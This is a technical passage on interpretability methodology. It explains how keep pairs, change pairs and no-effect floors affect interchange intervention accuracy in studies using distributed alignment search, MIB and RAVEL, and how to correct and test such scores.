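The first causal model was deliberately incomplete, with the output itself as its only variable. When this variable is swapped, the expected output is always the source's answer. DAS found an almost perfect subspace at the final position, as expected, since the answer has to be there. It also found a subspace at token 77 in layer 7, with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78.

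To interpret that number, suppose that the base and source inputs are independent. Each has the answer True with probability 62.5%, so their answers match with probability 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.53, which is the score of a location where the interchange has no effect on the output.

If the location carries only o3, the patched network combines the source's o3 with the base's value of o1 AND o2. When the source's o3 is true, which happens half the time, both the patched and the expected output are True. When the source's o3 is false, the patched output is the base's value of o1 AND o2, while the expected output is the source's. These agree with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The overall probability of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81.

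| What the patch does | Keep accuracy | Change accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 53% |
| Always gives True | 74% | 50% | 63% |
| Copies only o3 | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Copies the whole answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The measured 0.78 is about halfway between the floor and a perfect score, and 0.03 below what a location carrying only o3 would get. This comparison alone can't show what the location carries, because other mixtures of effects could also give 0.78. But when Puyin and colleagues later searched for each variable separately, they found o3 at the same token and layer.

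Even within this one task, the floor depends heavily on which variable is swapped. If it is o1 AND o2 instead of the output, the answer changes only when the base's o3 is false and the two values of o1 AND o2 differ. That happens on 19% of random pairs, so a location with no effect scores 81%, the same as the earlier partial carrier of the output. A location that carries only o1 would score 87.5%, just six points higher.

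### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Puyin and colleagues' method looks at which pairs fail instead of how many, so they didn't have to guess o3 in advance. They patch every input in a sample into every other one and connect two inputs if the swap gives the expected output in both directions. They then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. An exact search would be too slow, so the algorithm starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and adds others one at a time. The inputs left over form a second bucket. The search resembles the one Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2021 for measuring partial success.

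For the location at token 77, o1 AND o2 was false in nearly all inputs in the first bucket. The answer then equals o3, so a location that carries only o3 gives the expected output on every swap within the bucket. In the second bucket, o1 AND o2 was true. Swaps between buckets should work only half the time for such a location. For example, if o1 AND o2 is false in the base and true in the source, the expected output is True, but the patched network gives True only if the source's o3 is true.

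The boundary between the buckets therefore showed which distinction the location was missing. Puyin and colleagues added o1 AND o2 to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They also trained classifiers to predict the bucket of inputs outside the sample. These classifiers worked both with the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 and with features extracted from the model's internal state.

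The paper describes both buckets as having high interchange accuracy inside and low accuracy across, and takes this as a sign that the alignment is locally faithful. A no-effect location would produce the same pattern. The buckets would be the inputs answered True and the inputs answered False, and accuracy would be perfect inside each bucket and zero between them, because all the pairs inside a bucket would be keep pairs.

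High accuracy inside a bucket is informative only if the bucket contains change pairs. In the toy task's first bucket, the answers are True and False about equally often, so about half the pairs are change pairs. The second bucket has none, because every answer in it is True. When the researchers repeated the procedure for o1 AND o2 at an earlier location, o1 was false for every input in the main bucket. That made o1 AND o2 false as well, so no swap inside the bucket could change the answer. The useful evidence was that inputs with a true o1 and a false o2 ended up outside the bucket. At a no-effect location, they would have been inside it, since o1 AND o2 is also false for them.

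The same problem affects one of the paper's experiments on a pretrained model. Puyin and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to carry the language spoken in a city without affecting facts such as its country and time zone. Its overall interchange accuracy was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, with about 98% accuracy in each, and the paper calls the representation highly faithful in these regions. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the answer at English. A subspace with no effect on the language would also succeed on these pairs and fail on swaps between languages. Only about 10% of all pairs were connected, and a subspace with no effect would connect just the pairs of cities that share a language. The paper does not report change accuracy, which would show whether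 the trained subspace does more than this.

In another experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to retrieve a name from one of ten groups in a prompt, and the swapped variable was the group's position. The main bucket contained four of the ten positions. If these were equally common, a quarter of the pairs inside the bucket would be keep pairs. When a classifier assigned new inputs to the bucket, interchange accuracy inside it was 90% or 98%, depending on the classifier's features. Keep pairs therefore cannot account for most of that score.

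### What training and selection add

DAS is trained and tested on the same kind of pairs, so a large share of keep pairs also weakens the training signal. Neither of the two studies measured this effect, but a simple calculation suggests its size. DAS minimises cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives less probability to the expected output. Suppose the model gives 95% to its base answer and 5% to the other one. If 2% of the pairs are change pairs, a subspace with no effect has a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for giving each answer a probability of one half. This leaves little room for training to reduce the loss, and a training set of 20,000 pairs would contain only 400 in which the expected answer changes.

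With a change rate of 25%, the loss of the same subspace is 0.79, which is worse than an even guess, because cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. This high loss strongly pushes training to change something, but the easiest improvement may be to make the model less certain. Lowering the probability of the base answer from 95% to 75% on every pair would reduce the loss to 0.56 without changing any answers, so interchange accuracy would stay at the floor while the training curve improved.

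The version of DAS used on Alpaca can also end with no subspace, because it learns how many coordinates to swap. The loss in Wu's tutorial includes a penalty that grows with the size of the subspace. In a sample of 100 training runs, Wu and colleagues found some where the size had shrunk to zero, and interpreted these as locations without a significant causal role. Where training succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the state. A subspace of size zero replaces nothing, so the location scores exactly at the floor, even if a better training run could have found the variable there.

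Wu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported the best result, giving failed training as the reason. The method is supposed to find the best available subspace, and gradient descent can get stuck. But the best of three runs also tends to be the luckiest, and a researcher who then picks the highest cell in the heatmap selects for luck again.

How much luck contributes depends on whether the cells share test pairs and how many pairs each cell gets. If all cells share the same pairs, those with no effect tie exactly, because each reproduces the same base answers. If each cell has its own 1,000 pairs and the true floor is 0.60, chance moves a score up or down by about 1.5 percentage points, and the best of 100 cells with no effect would be expected to reach about 0.64. With 200 pairs per cell, it would be expected to reach about 0.69.

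By this estimate, sampling luck cannot explain the 0.72 for Bracket Identity on 1,000 test pairs. In a smaller experiment, the best cell could reach 0.69 even if none of the tested locations had any effect.

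## Choosing input pairs that expose a location with no effect

In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues measured the floor for each hypothesis and compared their scores with it. Researchers can also lower the floor by choosing pairs on which intervening at a location with no effect gives the wrong answer.

### Sorting candidate pairs

A researcher can build a test set in five steps:

1. Draw many more candidate pairs than the test needs.
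2. Run the causal model on each pair to get the expected output.
3. Label each pair as a change pair or a keep pair.
4. Work out what rival explanations predict for the same pair, and favour pairs on which they predict a different output.
5. Fix the share of each kind of pair.

The rivals in step 4 always include a location with no effect and a location that copies the source's whole answer. If the causal model has other variables, a location that carries one of them is also a rival.

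Take the price task again, with the hypothesis that a location carries the lower check. The price can lie below, between or above the bounds, which gives nine combinations of base and source. On four of them, the base answer, the source's answer and the expected output are all the same, so they cannot expose a location that does nothing or one that copies the answer. The following four are more useful:

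| Base price | Source price | Kind | Expected output | No effect | Source's answer copied | Upper check swapped instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below | above | change | Yes | No | No | No |
| between | below | change | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| between | above | keep | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| above | between | keep | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Score with equal shares* | | | *100%* | *50%* | *25%* | *0%* |

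When all nine combinations are equally common, doing nothing and copying the answer both score 67%, and swapping the upper check scores 33%. The selected pairs lower all three scores, while a location that carries only the lower check still scores 100%. Always answering Yes or always answering No scores 50%, because half the expected outputs are Yes and half are No.

### Pairs that always require a new answer

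The simplest mix contains only change pairs, which lowers the floor to zero. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used this design to study how language models learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They hypothesised that the model first infers the answer and then translates it into the examples' label words. If so, the inference stage should work the same way whether the labels are "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog".

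To test this, the researchers patched the whole state at the last token from a source prompt with the labels "true" and "false" into a base prompt that asked about a different sentence and used the labels "cat" and "dog". If the model answered "true" on the source, they picked a base on which it answered "dog". The expected output was then "cat", the base label corresponding to "true".

They called the share of pairs with the expected output the *flip rate*, which is interchange accuracy on a test set with a change rate of 100%. They chose the bases by the model's actual output rather than the correct answer, so a location with no effect scores zero even when the model answers incorrectly.

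The different label words also make it possible to distinguish a location that carries the inferred answer from one that already carries the finished output. The results for Gemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, show three stages:

| Layers | Typical output | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog" | leaves the base answer unchanged |
| 18–20 | "cat" | transfers the source's answer, which the model then expresses in the base's labels |
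| 21–27 | increasingly "true" | transfers the source's own output word |

In the middle layers, the flip rate was at least 70% for nearly all sets of label words.

Tao and colleagues also ran a control in which both prompts used "true" and "false". The expected output is then the same as the source's output, so copying that word counts as a success. With only these pairs, the late layers could have seemed to carry the inferred answer in a general form.

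Tao and colleagues considered a flip rate of 70% adequate and 90% very strong. A location with no effect would score zero, but a patch that destroyed the answer and left the model guessing between "cat" and "dog" would score about 50%. A flip rate of 70% is therefore only about 20 percentage points better than guessing.

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) designed pairs with three distinguishable outcomes for another task. They asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. In one of their examples, the source prompt contains 60 and 10, and the base prompt contains 3 and 10. Without a patch, the model answers 10 to the base prompt. If the patched state carried the value of the larger number, the model would answer 60. If it carried the position of the larger number, the model would answer 3, the first number in the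 base prompt.

Successful patches made the model output 3, so the researchers concluded that the model computes the position of the larger number and uses it to find the answer. To measure smaller effects, they compared the logits of the base's smaller and larger numbers. A patch that only reinserts the source's winning value cannot raise the logit of the smaller number, so it gets no credit on this measure.

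### Why the test also needs keep pairs

A test with only change pairs can reward a patch that changes too much. Suppose a researcher thinks a location carries a city's continent. In every change pair, the prompt asks for the continent and the expected answer is the source city's continent. A patch that replaces everything the model has stored about the city gets all these pairs right. It also changes the country and the language, but no pair would show this.

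Keep pairs can detect a patch that changes more than it should. If the prompt asks for a city's country and the researcher swaps only the continent, the answer should stay the same. A patch fails this test if it replaces the whole city or disrupts the computation enough to change the answer.

A keep pair is a useful check only if a patch that copies too much would change the answer. If the base and source are both French cities, a patch that replaces the whole city leaves the country at "France" and passes the test.

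Tao and colleagues had less need for keep pairs because they asked whether the entire state at a layer could connect two stages of processing. A claim about a specific variable is stronger because it implies that the location carries that variable and not the others. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests such claims on several tasks, with a different mix of pairs for each.

### Answer position and answer letter in multiple choice

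MIB's causal model for multiple-choice questions has two variables, the position of the correct option in the list and the letter printed next to it. Normally, one determines the other, so a location that carries the letter can appear to carry the position.

One of the benchmark's base prompts states that salmon meat is pink and asks for its colour. The options are A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink), so the answer is D. MIB's sources change the position of the correct option, the letters, or both:

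| Source | Source's answer | Expected output if position is swapped | Expected output if letter is swapped | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C | D |
| Letters become E, Z, F, L | L | D | L | D |
| Both changes | F | C | F | D |

When only the position changes between the two inputs, the two hypotheses predict the same output. When only the letters change, a location with no effect passes the test for position. When both change, the two hypotheses predict different outputs, and neither prediction matches the unchanged output that results from intervening on a location with no effect.

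The benchmark averages the three kinds of pairs, so a location with no effect should score 33% for position and 0% for the letter. Copying the source's answer should also score 33% for position, but 100% for the letter. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured the floor by swapping random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as those trained with DAS. For position, the random subspaces scored 33% in every model, both on average over the layers and in the best layer.

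Whole-state patching averaged 43% to 49% for position across the benchmark's two multiple-choice tasks, one about colours and one about school science. This is only 10 to 16 points above the floor. DAS averaged 74% to 78%, so most of its score cannot come from keep pairs.

The random subspaces worked less well as a control for the letter. A location with no effect should score zero, but they averaged between 7% and 19%, and their best layers reached 18% to 31%. This is probably because MIB uses half of the state's dimensions for the letter, compared with 16 for the position, and swapping a random subspace that large can easily change the answer.

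Whole-state patching reached 99% or 100% for the letter in its best layer. This is weak evidence of where the model first represents the letter, because the final state at the last token always determines the output. The averages over all layers are more informative, ranging from 35% to 77% for whole-state patching and from 86% to 95% for DAS.

### One attribute of a city at a time

MIB also includes part of RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The entities are cities, and the attributes are continent, country and language. A typical base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of". Half the source prompts are about a different attribute from the one in the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the source city.

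For each variable, half the base prompts ask for the swapped attribute and half for another one. If the base and source cities differ in every attribute, the scores should be as follows:

| What the patch does | Prompt asks for the swapped attribute | Prompt asks for another attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Replaces everything about the city | 100% | 0% | 50% |
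| Copies the source's next word | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Replaces only the swapped attribute | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying the next word fails because the source prompt asks a different question or none. The 50% floor also depends on which cities are paired. If a fifth of the pairs shared a continent, a location with no effect would score 60% for the continent.

Whole-state patching averaged between 45% and 53% over the layers, close to the 50% in the table. MIB tested two tokens, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and used the better one at each layer. In early layers, patching the city's name replaces the city. In late layers, the model has already passed the information on, so the same patch doesn't change the output. Both cases give about 50%. Averages slightly below 50% suggest that the mix was not exactly even or that some patches disrupted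 the answer.

DAS averaged between 57% and 75%. Its best layers reached 64% to 85%, compared with 53% to 62% for the best layers of whole-state patching. DAS scored lowest on the country in Llama-3.1-8B, where its best layer was only 14 points above the floor.

A score of 64% can also come from different kinds of failure. Interchanging the subspace might preserve every answer that should stay the same but correctly change only 28% of the others, or it might succeed on 64% of each half.

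The original RAVEL benchmark, by Huang and colleagues (2024), scores these two requirements separately. Its Cause score measures how often a patch changes the targeted attribute as intended, and its Isolate score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. Doing nothing gives a Cause score of 0% and an Isolate score of 100%, while replacing the whole city gives the reverse, so both patches average 50%.

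### Better results on the same pairs

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a simple non-linear function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. The table compares the simpler version with the benchmark's own results for Llama-3.1-8B on RAVEL. Each cell gives the average over the layers, followed by the best layer in brackets.

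| Swapped attribute | Whole-state patching | DAS | DAS with a simple non-linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 53% (62%) | 75% (83%) | 84% (89%) |
| Country | 47% (53%) | 58% (64%) | 70% (79%) |
| Language | 47% (57%) | 63% (70%) | 72% (79%) |

For the country, the best layer's accuracy rose from 14 to 29 points above the floor. An intervention that does nothing and one that replaces the whole city both score about 50% on these pairs, so neither could have produced this gain.

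It is less clear whether the new method found a variable that the model itself uses. Arad and colleagues warn that highly expressive non-linear methods can find almost any feature, including features that are not in the model, and call for further validation. Better input pairs cannot fully solve this problem, because a method that constructs the variable, rather than finding it in the model, could give the expected output on every pair. The version with the added neural network is more flexible, but it did about as well as the simpler one on RAVEL.

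### The carry in two-digit addition

For addition, MIB tests whether a model computes the carry from the ones column as a separate variable. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If the source is 30 + 47, its carry is 0, and the expected output after the swap is 32.

Half of the benchmark's pairs have randomly chosen sources. In the other half, the source introduces a carry where the base has none and removes it where the base has one, as the paper's appendix explains. The main text describes these as pairs that "do not change the carry-the-one variable", but its own example does change it. The ones digits add up to 12 in the base, 17 + 75, but only to 2 in the source, 11 + 71. The example in the paper's table of prompts, 27 + 64 with 21 + 60, also removes the carry.

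If all ones digits are equally common, a sum has a carry 45% of the time, so a random base and source have the same carry 50.5% of the time. A location with no effect therefore succeeds on about half of the random pairs and fails on all the pairs chosen to change the carry, for an overall score of about 25%. Muratore and Mathis measured 26% with random subspaces. If the random half had really left the carry unchanged, the floor would have been 50%.

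Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance. The five methods they tested averaged 29% to 33%, only a few points above the 25% floor. At their best layers, the methods reached 35% to 44%, which is too high to be explained by patches that do nothing. But these scores are not good evidence of a carry variable either, because the pairs that change the carry have another weakness.

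In both published examples of these pairs, the source's answer is also the expected output. With 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, removing the carry changes the base's answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer. A patch that copies the source's whole answer, or just its tens digit, would succeed even if the patched location didn't represent the carry.

| What the patch does | Pairs that change the carry | Random pairs | Overall |
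|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Copies the source's answer | 100% | about 0% | about 50% |
| Swaps only the carry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS averaged 54% and reached 65% in its best layer, against a floor of 25%. These scores look like partial success only when the two kinds of pairs are combined. Mueller and colleagues also plotted them separately. On the carry-changing pairs, the variable seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers, but on the random pairs they report "a total failure". They concluded that the location probably represents the tens digit of the answer, which matches the carry perfectly in the carry-changing pairs.

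The selected pairs were meant to be cleaner than random ones. They hold the tens digits of the inputs and part of the output fixed, which makes side effects of the patch less likely but also makes the carry and the answer's tens digit change together. Patching from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 avoids this problem because each effect gives a different answer. Swapping the carry gives 32, copying the source's answer gives 77, copying only its tens digit gives 72, and a patch with no effect gives 42.

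Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. In the 2025 shared task, the simple non-linear version of DAS averaged 53% for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B and reached 65% at its best layer. This is practically the same as ordinary DAS, so this kind of non-linearity did not help. Muratore and Mathis found that versions of the MIB paper disagree on the addition scores. They used the most recent version, whose scores they could reproduce from the released code, and this report uses the same version.

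### A task scored by logit difference

MIB's remaining task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The causal model has one variable for the name of the subject (John) and one for its position among the first two names. Instead of a word, it predicts the logit difference between the two names:

0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

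Each signal is 1 if the swap leaves the variable unchanged and −1 if the swap reverses it. The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better and the floor for interchange accuracy does not apply. The error for a location with no effect is still predictable, because the logit difference stays near 2.82 when reversing the position should lower it to −1.19.

The benchmark uses three kinds of sources, and each variable is reversed in two of them. If all three kinds count equally, a location with no effect has an error of about 10.7 for position and 1.6 for the name, plus the ordinary variation between prompts. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position, which is clearly better than a location with no effect. Its error of 2.08 for the name is hard to judge without knowing how much the prompts vary, because reversing the name should change the logit difference by only 1.5.

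### How pairing affects learned subspaces

Pairs also matter when researchers train a subspace. A curated training set provides a suitable source for each base and the expected output from the causal model. Muratore and Mathis varied these two separately for the answer position in multiple-choice questions, at layer 17 of Gemma-2. They shuffled the sources among the bases, and replaced the expected output with a target derived from Gemma-2's own predictions.

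| Training pairs | Expected output from the causal model | Target from the model's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Same sources, shuffled | 90.1% | 89.9% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, not much more than the variation between training runs. The choice of available sources mattered more. When the researchers drew sources only from the 108 prompts that also served as bases, accuracy fell to 84.2%. With random pairs from all 383 eligible prompts, it was 90.8%, close to the best result with curated pairs.

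These results suggest that a varied set of sources can make up for a lack of careful pairing during training. But multiple choice favours random pairing. If the four positions are equally common, two random prompts have different positions 75% of the time, so most random pairs are change pairs. The experiment covers one variable at one layer of one model, so it cannot show how quickly the results get worse as change pairs become rarer.

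Test pairs still need to be chosen carefully. Training can succeed even when many pairs do not separate the hypotheses, as long as enough others do, but in a test, each pair that does not separate them counts in favor of both.

### What selected pairs leave out

Selected pairs can differ systematically from the inputs a model normally receives. Hindupur and colleagues used only numbers with different leading digits, because Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time and they scored the first digit of the answer. They also required the two numbers to be at least about 10 apart. This excludes roughly a fifth of all pairs of two-digit numbers, including the closest comparisons, such as 47 with 42. The experiment does not test whether the model uses the same mechanism for those pairs.

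Another common filter removes inputs the model answers incorrectly. MIB discards an example if the model is wrong on the base or on any of its sources. This keeps the floor easy to calculate, but it can remove much of the data. Gemma-2 gets 65% of the addition problems right. If errors on base and source were independent, only 42% of the pairs would remain, and a higher share of their problems would be easy for the model.

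Muratore and Mathis show that this filter can affect which subspace looks better. Using school science questions, including ones Gemma-2 answered incorrectly, they trained one subspace in the model on its own predictions and another on the correct answers. They then tested whether a patch transferred the model's answer from source to base, even if that answer was wrong.

| Test | Trained on the model's own predictions | Trained on the correct answers |
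|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose source the model answers incorrectly | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| MIB's score, on correctly answered inputs only | 70.0% | 71.5% |

The subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher than the other on the benchmark's filtered pairs, but almost 14 points lower on the 111 pairs whose source the model answered wrongly. Selecting by the filtered score would therefore pick the less suitable subspace for finding out what the model represents, including when it is wrong.

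Changing the format of the prompts can reveal further limits. Muratore and Mathis relabelled the options and tested the subspaces trained for the answer position without retraining them. When both prompts had lowercase letters, every subspace transferred the position perfectly. When only the source had digits as labels, the transfer worked on 92% to 96% of pairs. But when the base had digits, it worked on only 45% to 49%, even though the model correctly answered 95% of the questions with digit labels.

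The researchers infer that the subspace represents position independently of the source's labels, but that the model does not rely on that subspace alone when the base uses digits. The original pairs could not have shown this, however well they separated position from letter, because none used digits as labels in the base.

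## Floors, corrected scores and separate accuracies

Researchers who reuse a benchmark or reanalyse published results have to use the existing pairs, so a location with no effect may score well above zero. They can still choose what to compare a score with and how to break it down.

### Four floors

Every interchange test already includes the model's answers to the base inputs without a patch. Scoring these answers against the expected outputs gives the *unpatched floor*, which is exactly what a no-effect location would score on the same pairs. This floor accounts for the model's mistakes without assuming how they are spread over keep and change pairs. However, leaving the output unchanged is only one way to score well without carrying the variable. In the test of whether three digits add up to 20 or more, for example, a patch that always produces No beats the floor by six points without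 transferring anything about the digits.

The *most frequent label* is the right floor for patches that push the model towards one answer. This label must be the most frequent expected output, which can differ from the most frequent answer to the base inputs. The floor can be too low for a location that does nothing. When all three positions of the price are equally common, always answering No scores 56%, while patching a location that does nothing scores 67%. With the 56% floor alone, that location would seem to have an effect of 11 points.

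For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues got their floors of about 0.50 and 0.60 from a *random rotation*, a control that swaps a random subspace instead of a trained one. This accounts for the effect of replacing any part of the state, but at an informative location, a random subspace also carries some of the information. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. So a random subspace with half of the state's dimensions has, on average, half of the whole state's effect on the log odds. That can be enough to change the answer, as it probably was for the random subspaces in MIB's test of the answer letter.

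The result of a random control also depends on which subspace is drawn. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, used small transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct pair of directions in the state was known at each step. He removed the correct pair, recorded how the logits changed, and measured how well 500 random pairs could account for that change on new inputs. At four intermediate steps, the relative error was nearly zero for the correct pair, about 0.6 to 0.7 for a typical random pair, and 0.009 to 0.058 for the best random pair. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. The experiment rescaled directions instead of swapping them between inputs, so its numbers don't carry over to interchange accuracy. Still, a single random subspace is a poor control when draws can differ this much. The average and spread over many draws,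 all of the same size as the trained subspace, are more informative.

The last option is to repeat the procedure at a *location known to be irrelevant*, such as the token before the price in the Alpaca study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this in a network's early layers, where patching should fail, using pairs whose target tokens differed. Interchange accuracy there was 0, as it should be when all the pairs are change pairs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested a published account of how GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence with two names. The account assigns roles to certain attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. As a control, the paper patched heads that have no such role.

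An irrelevant location is an especially useful control for trained subspaces, because it shows how high training can push the score when the variable is absent. But it is hard to know that a location is irrelevant. A head without a named role may still contribute to the answer, and Alpaca's control token could hold the bounds. If base and source are identical up to the control token, its state is the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and the control only repeats the unpatched floor.

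| Floor | Accounts for unchanged answers | Accounts for constant answers | Accounts for damage from any swap | Accounts for flexible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched output | yes | no | no | no |
| Most frequent label | no | yes | no | no |
| Random rotation | partly | no | yes | no |
| Irrelevant location, trained subspace | yes | yes | partly | yes |

The unpatched output is the best zero point because it means the same thing in every experiment. The other floors are better reported beside it, as scores a location should exceed before its result counts as evidence for the hypothesis.

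### Correcting a score for its floor

With a floor in hand, researchers can rescale interchange accuracy so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (IIA − floor) / (1 − floor)

A location with an interchange accuracy of 83% has a corrected score of 0.32 if the floor for the pairs is 75%, and 0.66 if the floor is 50%. Wu and colleagues coloured their Alpaca heatmaps in a similar way, with task accuracy instead of 1 at the top of the scale.

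The correction removes the credit for having no effect, but it can also remove the credit for a real effect. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are change pairs and the model answers every base input correctly, so the floor is 75%. One location has no effect, while another gives the expected output on 60% of the change pairs but also alters 20% of the answers that should stay the same.

| Location | Keep accuracy | Change accuracy | IIA | Corrected score | Balanced accuracy |
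|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partly effective | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 |

Out of 1,000 pairs, the partly effective location gets 150 change pairs right and 150 keep pairs wrong. Its interchange accuracy therefore equals the floor, so the corrected score is 0 for both locations.

Substituting 1 − *c* for the floor shows why:

corrected score = change accuracy − ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (1 − keep accuracy)

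When *c* is 25%, the fraction is 3, so each point lost on keep pairs cancels three points of change accuracy. When *c* is 2%, the fraction is 49, so a location that got every change pair right would have a corrected score of 0 if it failed on about 2% of the keep pairs. The score's penalty for side effects therefore depends on the mix of pairs, which may be unrelated to how much side effects matter for the hypothesis.

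*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of keep and change accuracy, so it gives the two kinds of pair equal weight whatever their shares. It distinguishes the two locations in the table, which score 0.50 and 0.70. MIB's version of RAVEL gets nearly the same balance through its choice of pairs.

But balanced accuracy can also mislead. On RAVEL's pairs, replacing the whole city scores 0.50, the same as doing nothing. In the AND example, copying the source's whole answer scores 0.75, more than the partly effective location, even though this doesn't isolate the lower check.

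Researchers should therefore report keep accuracy and change accuracy separately, with the number of pairs used to compute each, because change pairs can be scarce. If only 20 of 1,000 pairs are change pairs, a change accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

When a task has more than two possible answers, it also helps to count how often the patch left the answer unchanged on change pairs. A change accuracy of zero could mean that the patch did nothing or that it produced a wrong new answer every time. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which studies how multimodal language models handle spatial facts, reports both counts for its control patches. In 120 attempts, one of these patches never produced its target answer and left the original answer unchanged 117 times. It evidently failed because it rarely changed the answer, not because it disrupted the model.

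### Using the same pairs for the floor

Researchers should score the unpatched floor on the same pairs as the location. If the network's runs are deterministic, a location with no effect then matches the floor exactly, because the patched and unpatched answers are identical on every pair.

If the floor and the score are computed on separate sets of pairs, a location that does nothing may no longer score exactly at its floor. With 400 pairs and a true value of 75%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two separately drawn sets has a standard error of about 3 points, so a location that does nothing would land more than 6 points from its floor roughly one time in 20. The correction magnifies this error, because dividing by 1 − 0.75 turns a gap of 6 points into a corrected score of 0.24. A floor calculated from the expected change rate can also be off, because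 a set of 400 pairs drawn at random with a change rate of 25% will often contain 90 or 110 change pairs instead of 100.

Shared pairs also make it possible to compare the patched and unpatched outputs one by one. *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026) proposes such a record for a different kind of intervention, which is meant to improve a model's answers. It sorts every input into one of four groups, according to whether the answer was correct before the intervention and whether it was correct afterwards. For an interchange test, "correct" becomes "equal to the expected output". These are the counts for the two locations above, for 1,000 pairs:

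| Unpatched output | Patched output | No effect | Partly effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| as expected | as expected | 750 | 600 |
| as expected | not as expected (lost) | 0 | 150 |
| not as expected | as expected (gained) | 0 | 150 |
| not as expected | not as expected | 250 | 100 |

Interchange accuracy is the unpatched floor plus the share of pairs gained minus the share lost. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) breaks accuracy down the same way, as the original accuracy plus corrected answers minus broken ones. The identity holds even when the model makes mistakes on the base inputs. If it makes none, all gained pairs are change pairs and all lost pairs are keep pairs.

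McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the gained and lost pairs. It asks how likely so uneven a split would be if a patch were as likely to gain a pair as to lose one. Here are two locations tested on 400 pairs with a floor of 75%:

| Gained | Lost | IIA | Change accuracy | Keep accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 80% | 24% | 98.7% | 0.0002 |
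| 60 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 86.7% | 0.06 |

Both locations score 5 points above the floor. If the floor came from a separate set of 400 pairs, neither gap would be statistically significant (p = 0.09). The paired test gives strong evidence of a net gain for the location that changes few answers, but only weak evidence for the one that changes many.

The second location has the larger effect on the answers, but the test shows only that its gains and losses are nearly balanced. With 150 gained and 150 lost, the p-value would be 1. In a deterministic network, a single changed answer is enough to show that a location has an effect on the pairs tested, so no significance test is needed for that. A more useful paired test compares the trained subspace with a control swap of the same size, such as one using a random rotation, separately on the change pairs and the keep pairs. It shows whether the trained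 subspace produces more of the expected changes or fewer of the unwanted ones than the control.

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which often isn't true. The main experiment in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* has 384 rows, but they come from repeated interventions on 16 pairs, and the paper warns against counting them as 384 separate problems. A bootstrap can account for this repetition by repeatedly drawing inputs from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's measurements together. When the same input appears in many pairs of an interchange test, researchers should likewise resample inputs, not individual pairs.

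### Measuring effects that leave the answer unchanged

Keep and change accuracy depend only on which answer the model gives, so they miss effects too small to change it. To detect these effects, researchers measure the logit difference between two answers, which equals the log odds of one over the other.

When a patch cuts the base answer's lead over the expected answer from 4 logits to 1, the base answer goes from about 55 times as probable as the expected one to less than 3 times. *Normalised recovery* expresses the shift as a share of the distance between the base run and the source run:

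recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

where each term is the log odds of the expected answer over the base answer in that run. If the expected answer leads by 4 logits in the source run, the recovery is (−1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 37.5%. A patch that does nothing has a recovery of 0%.

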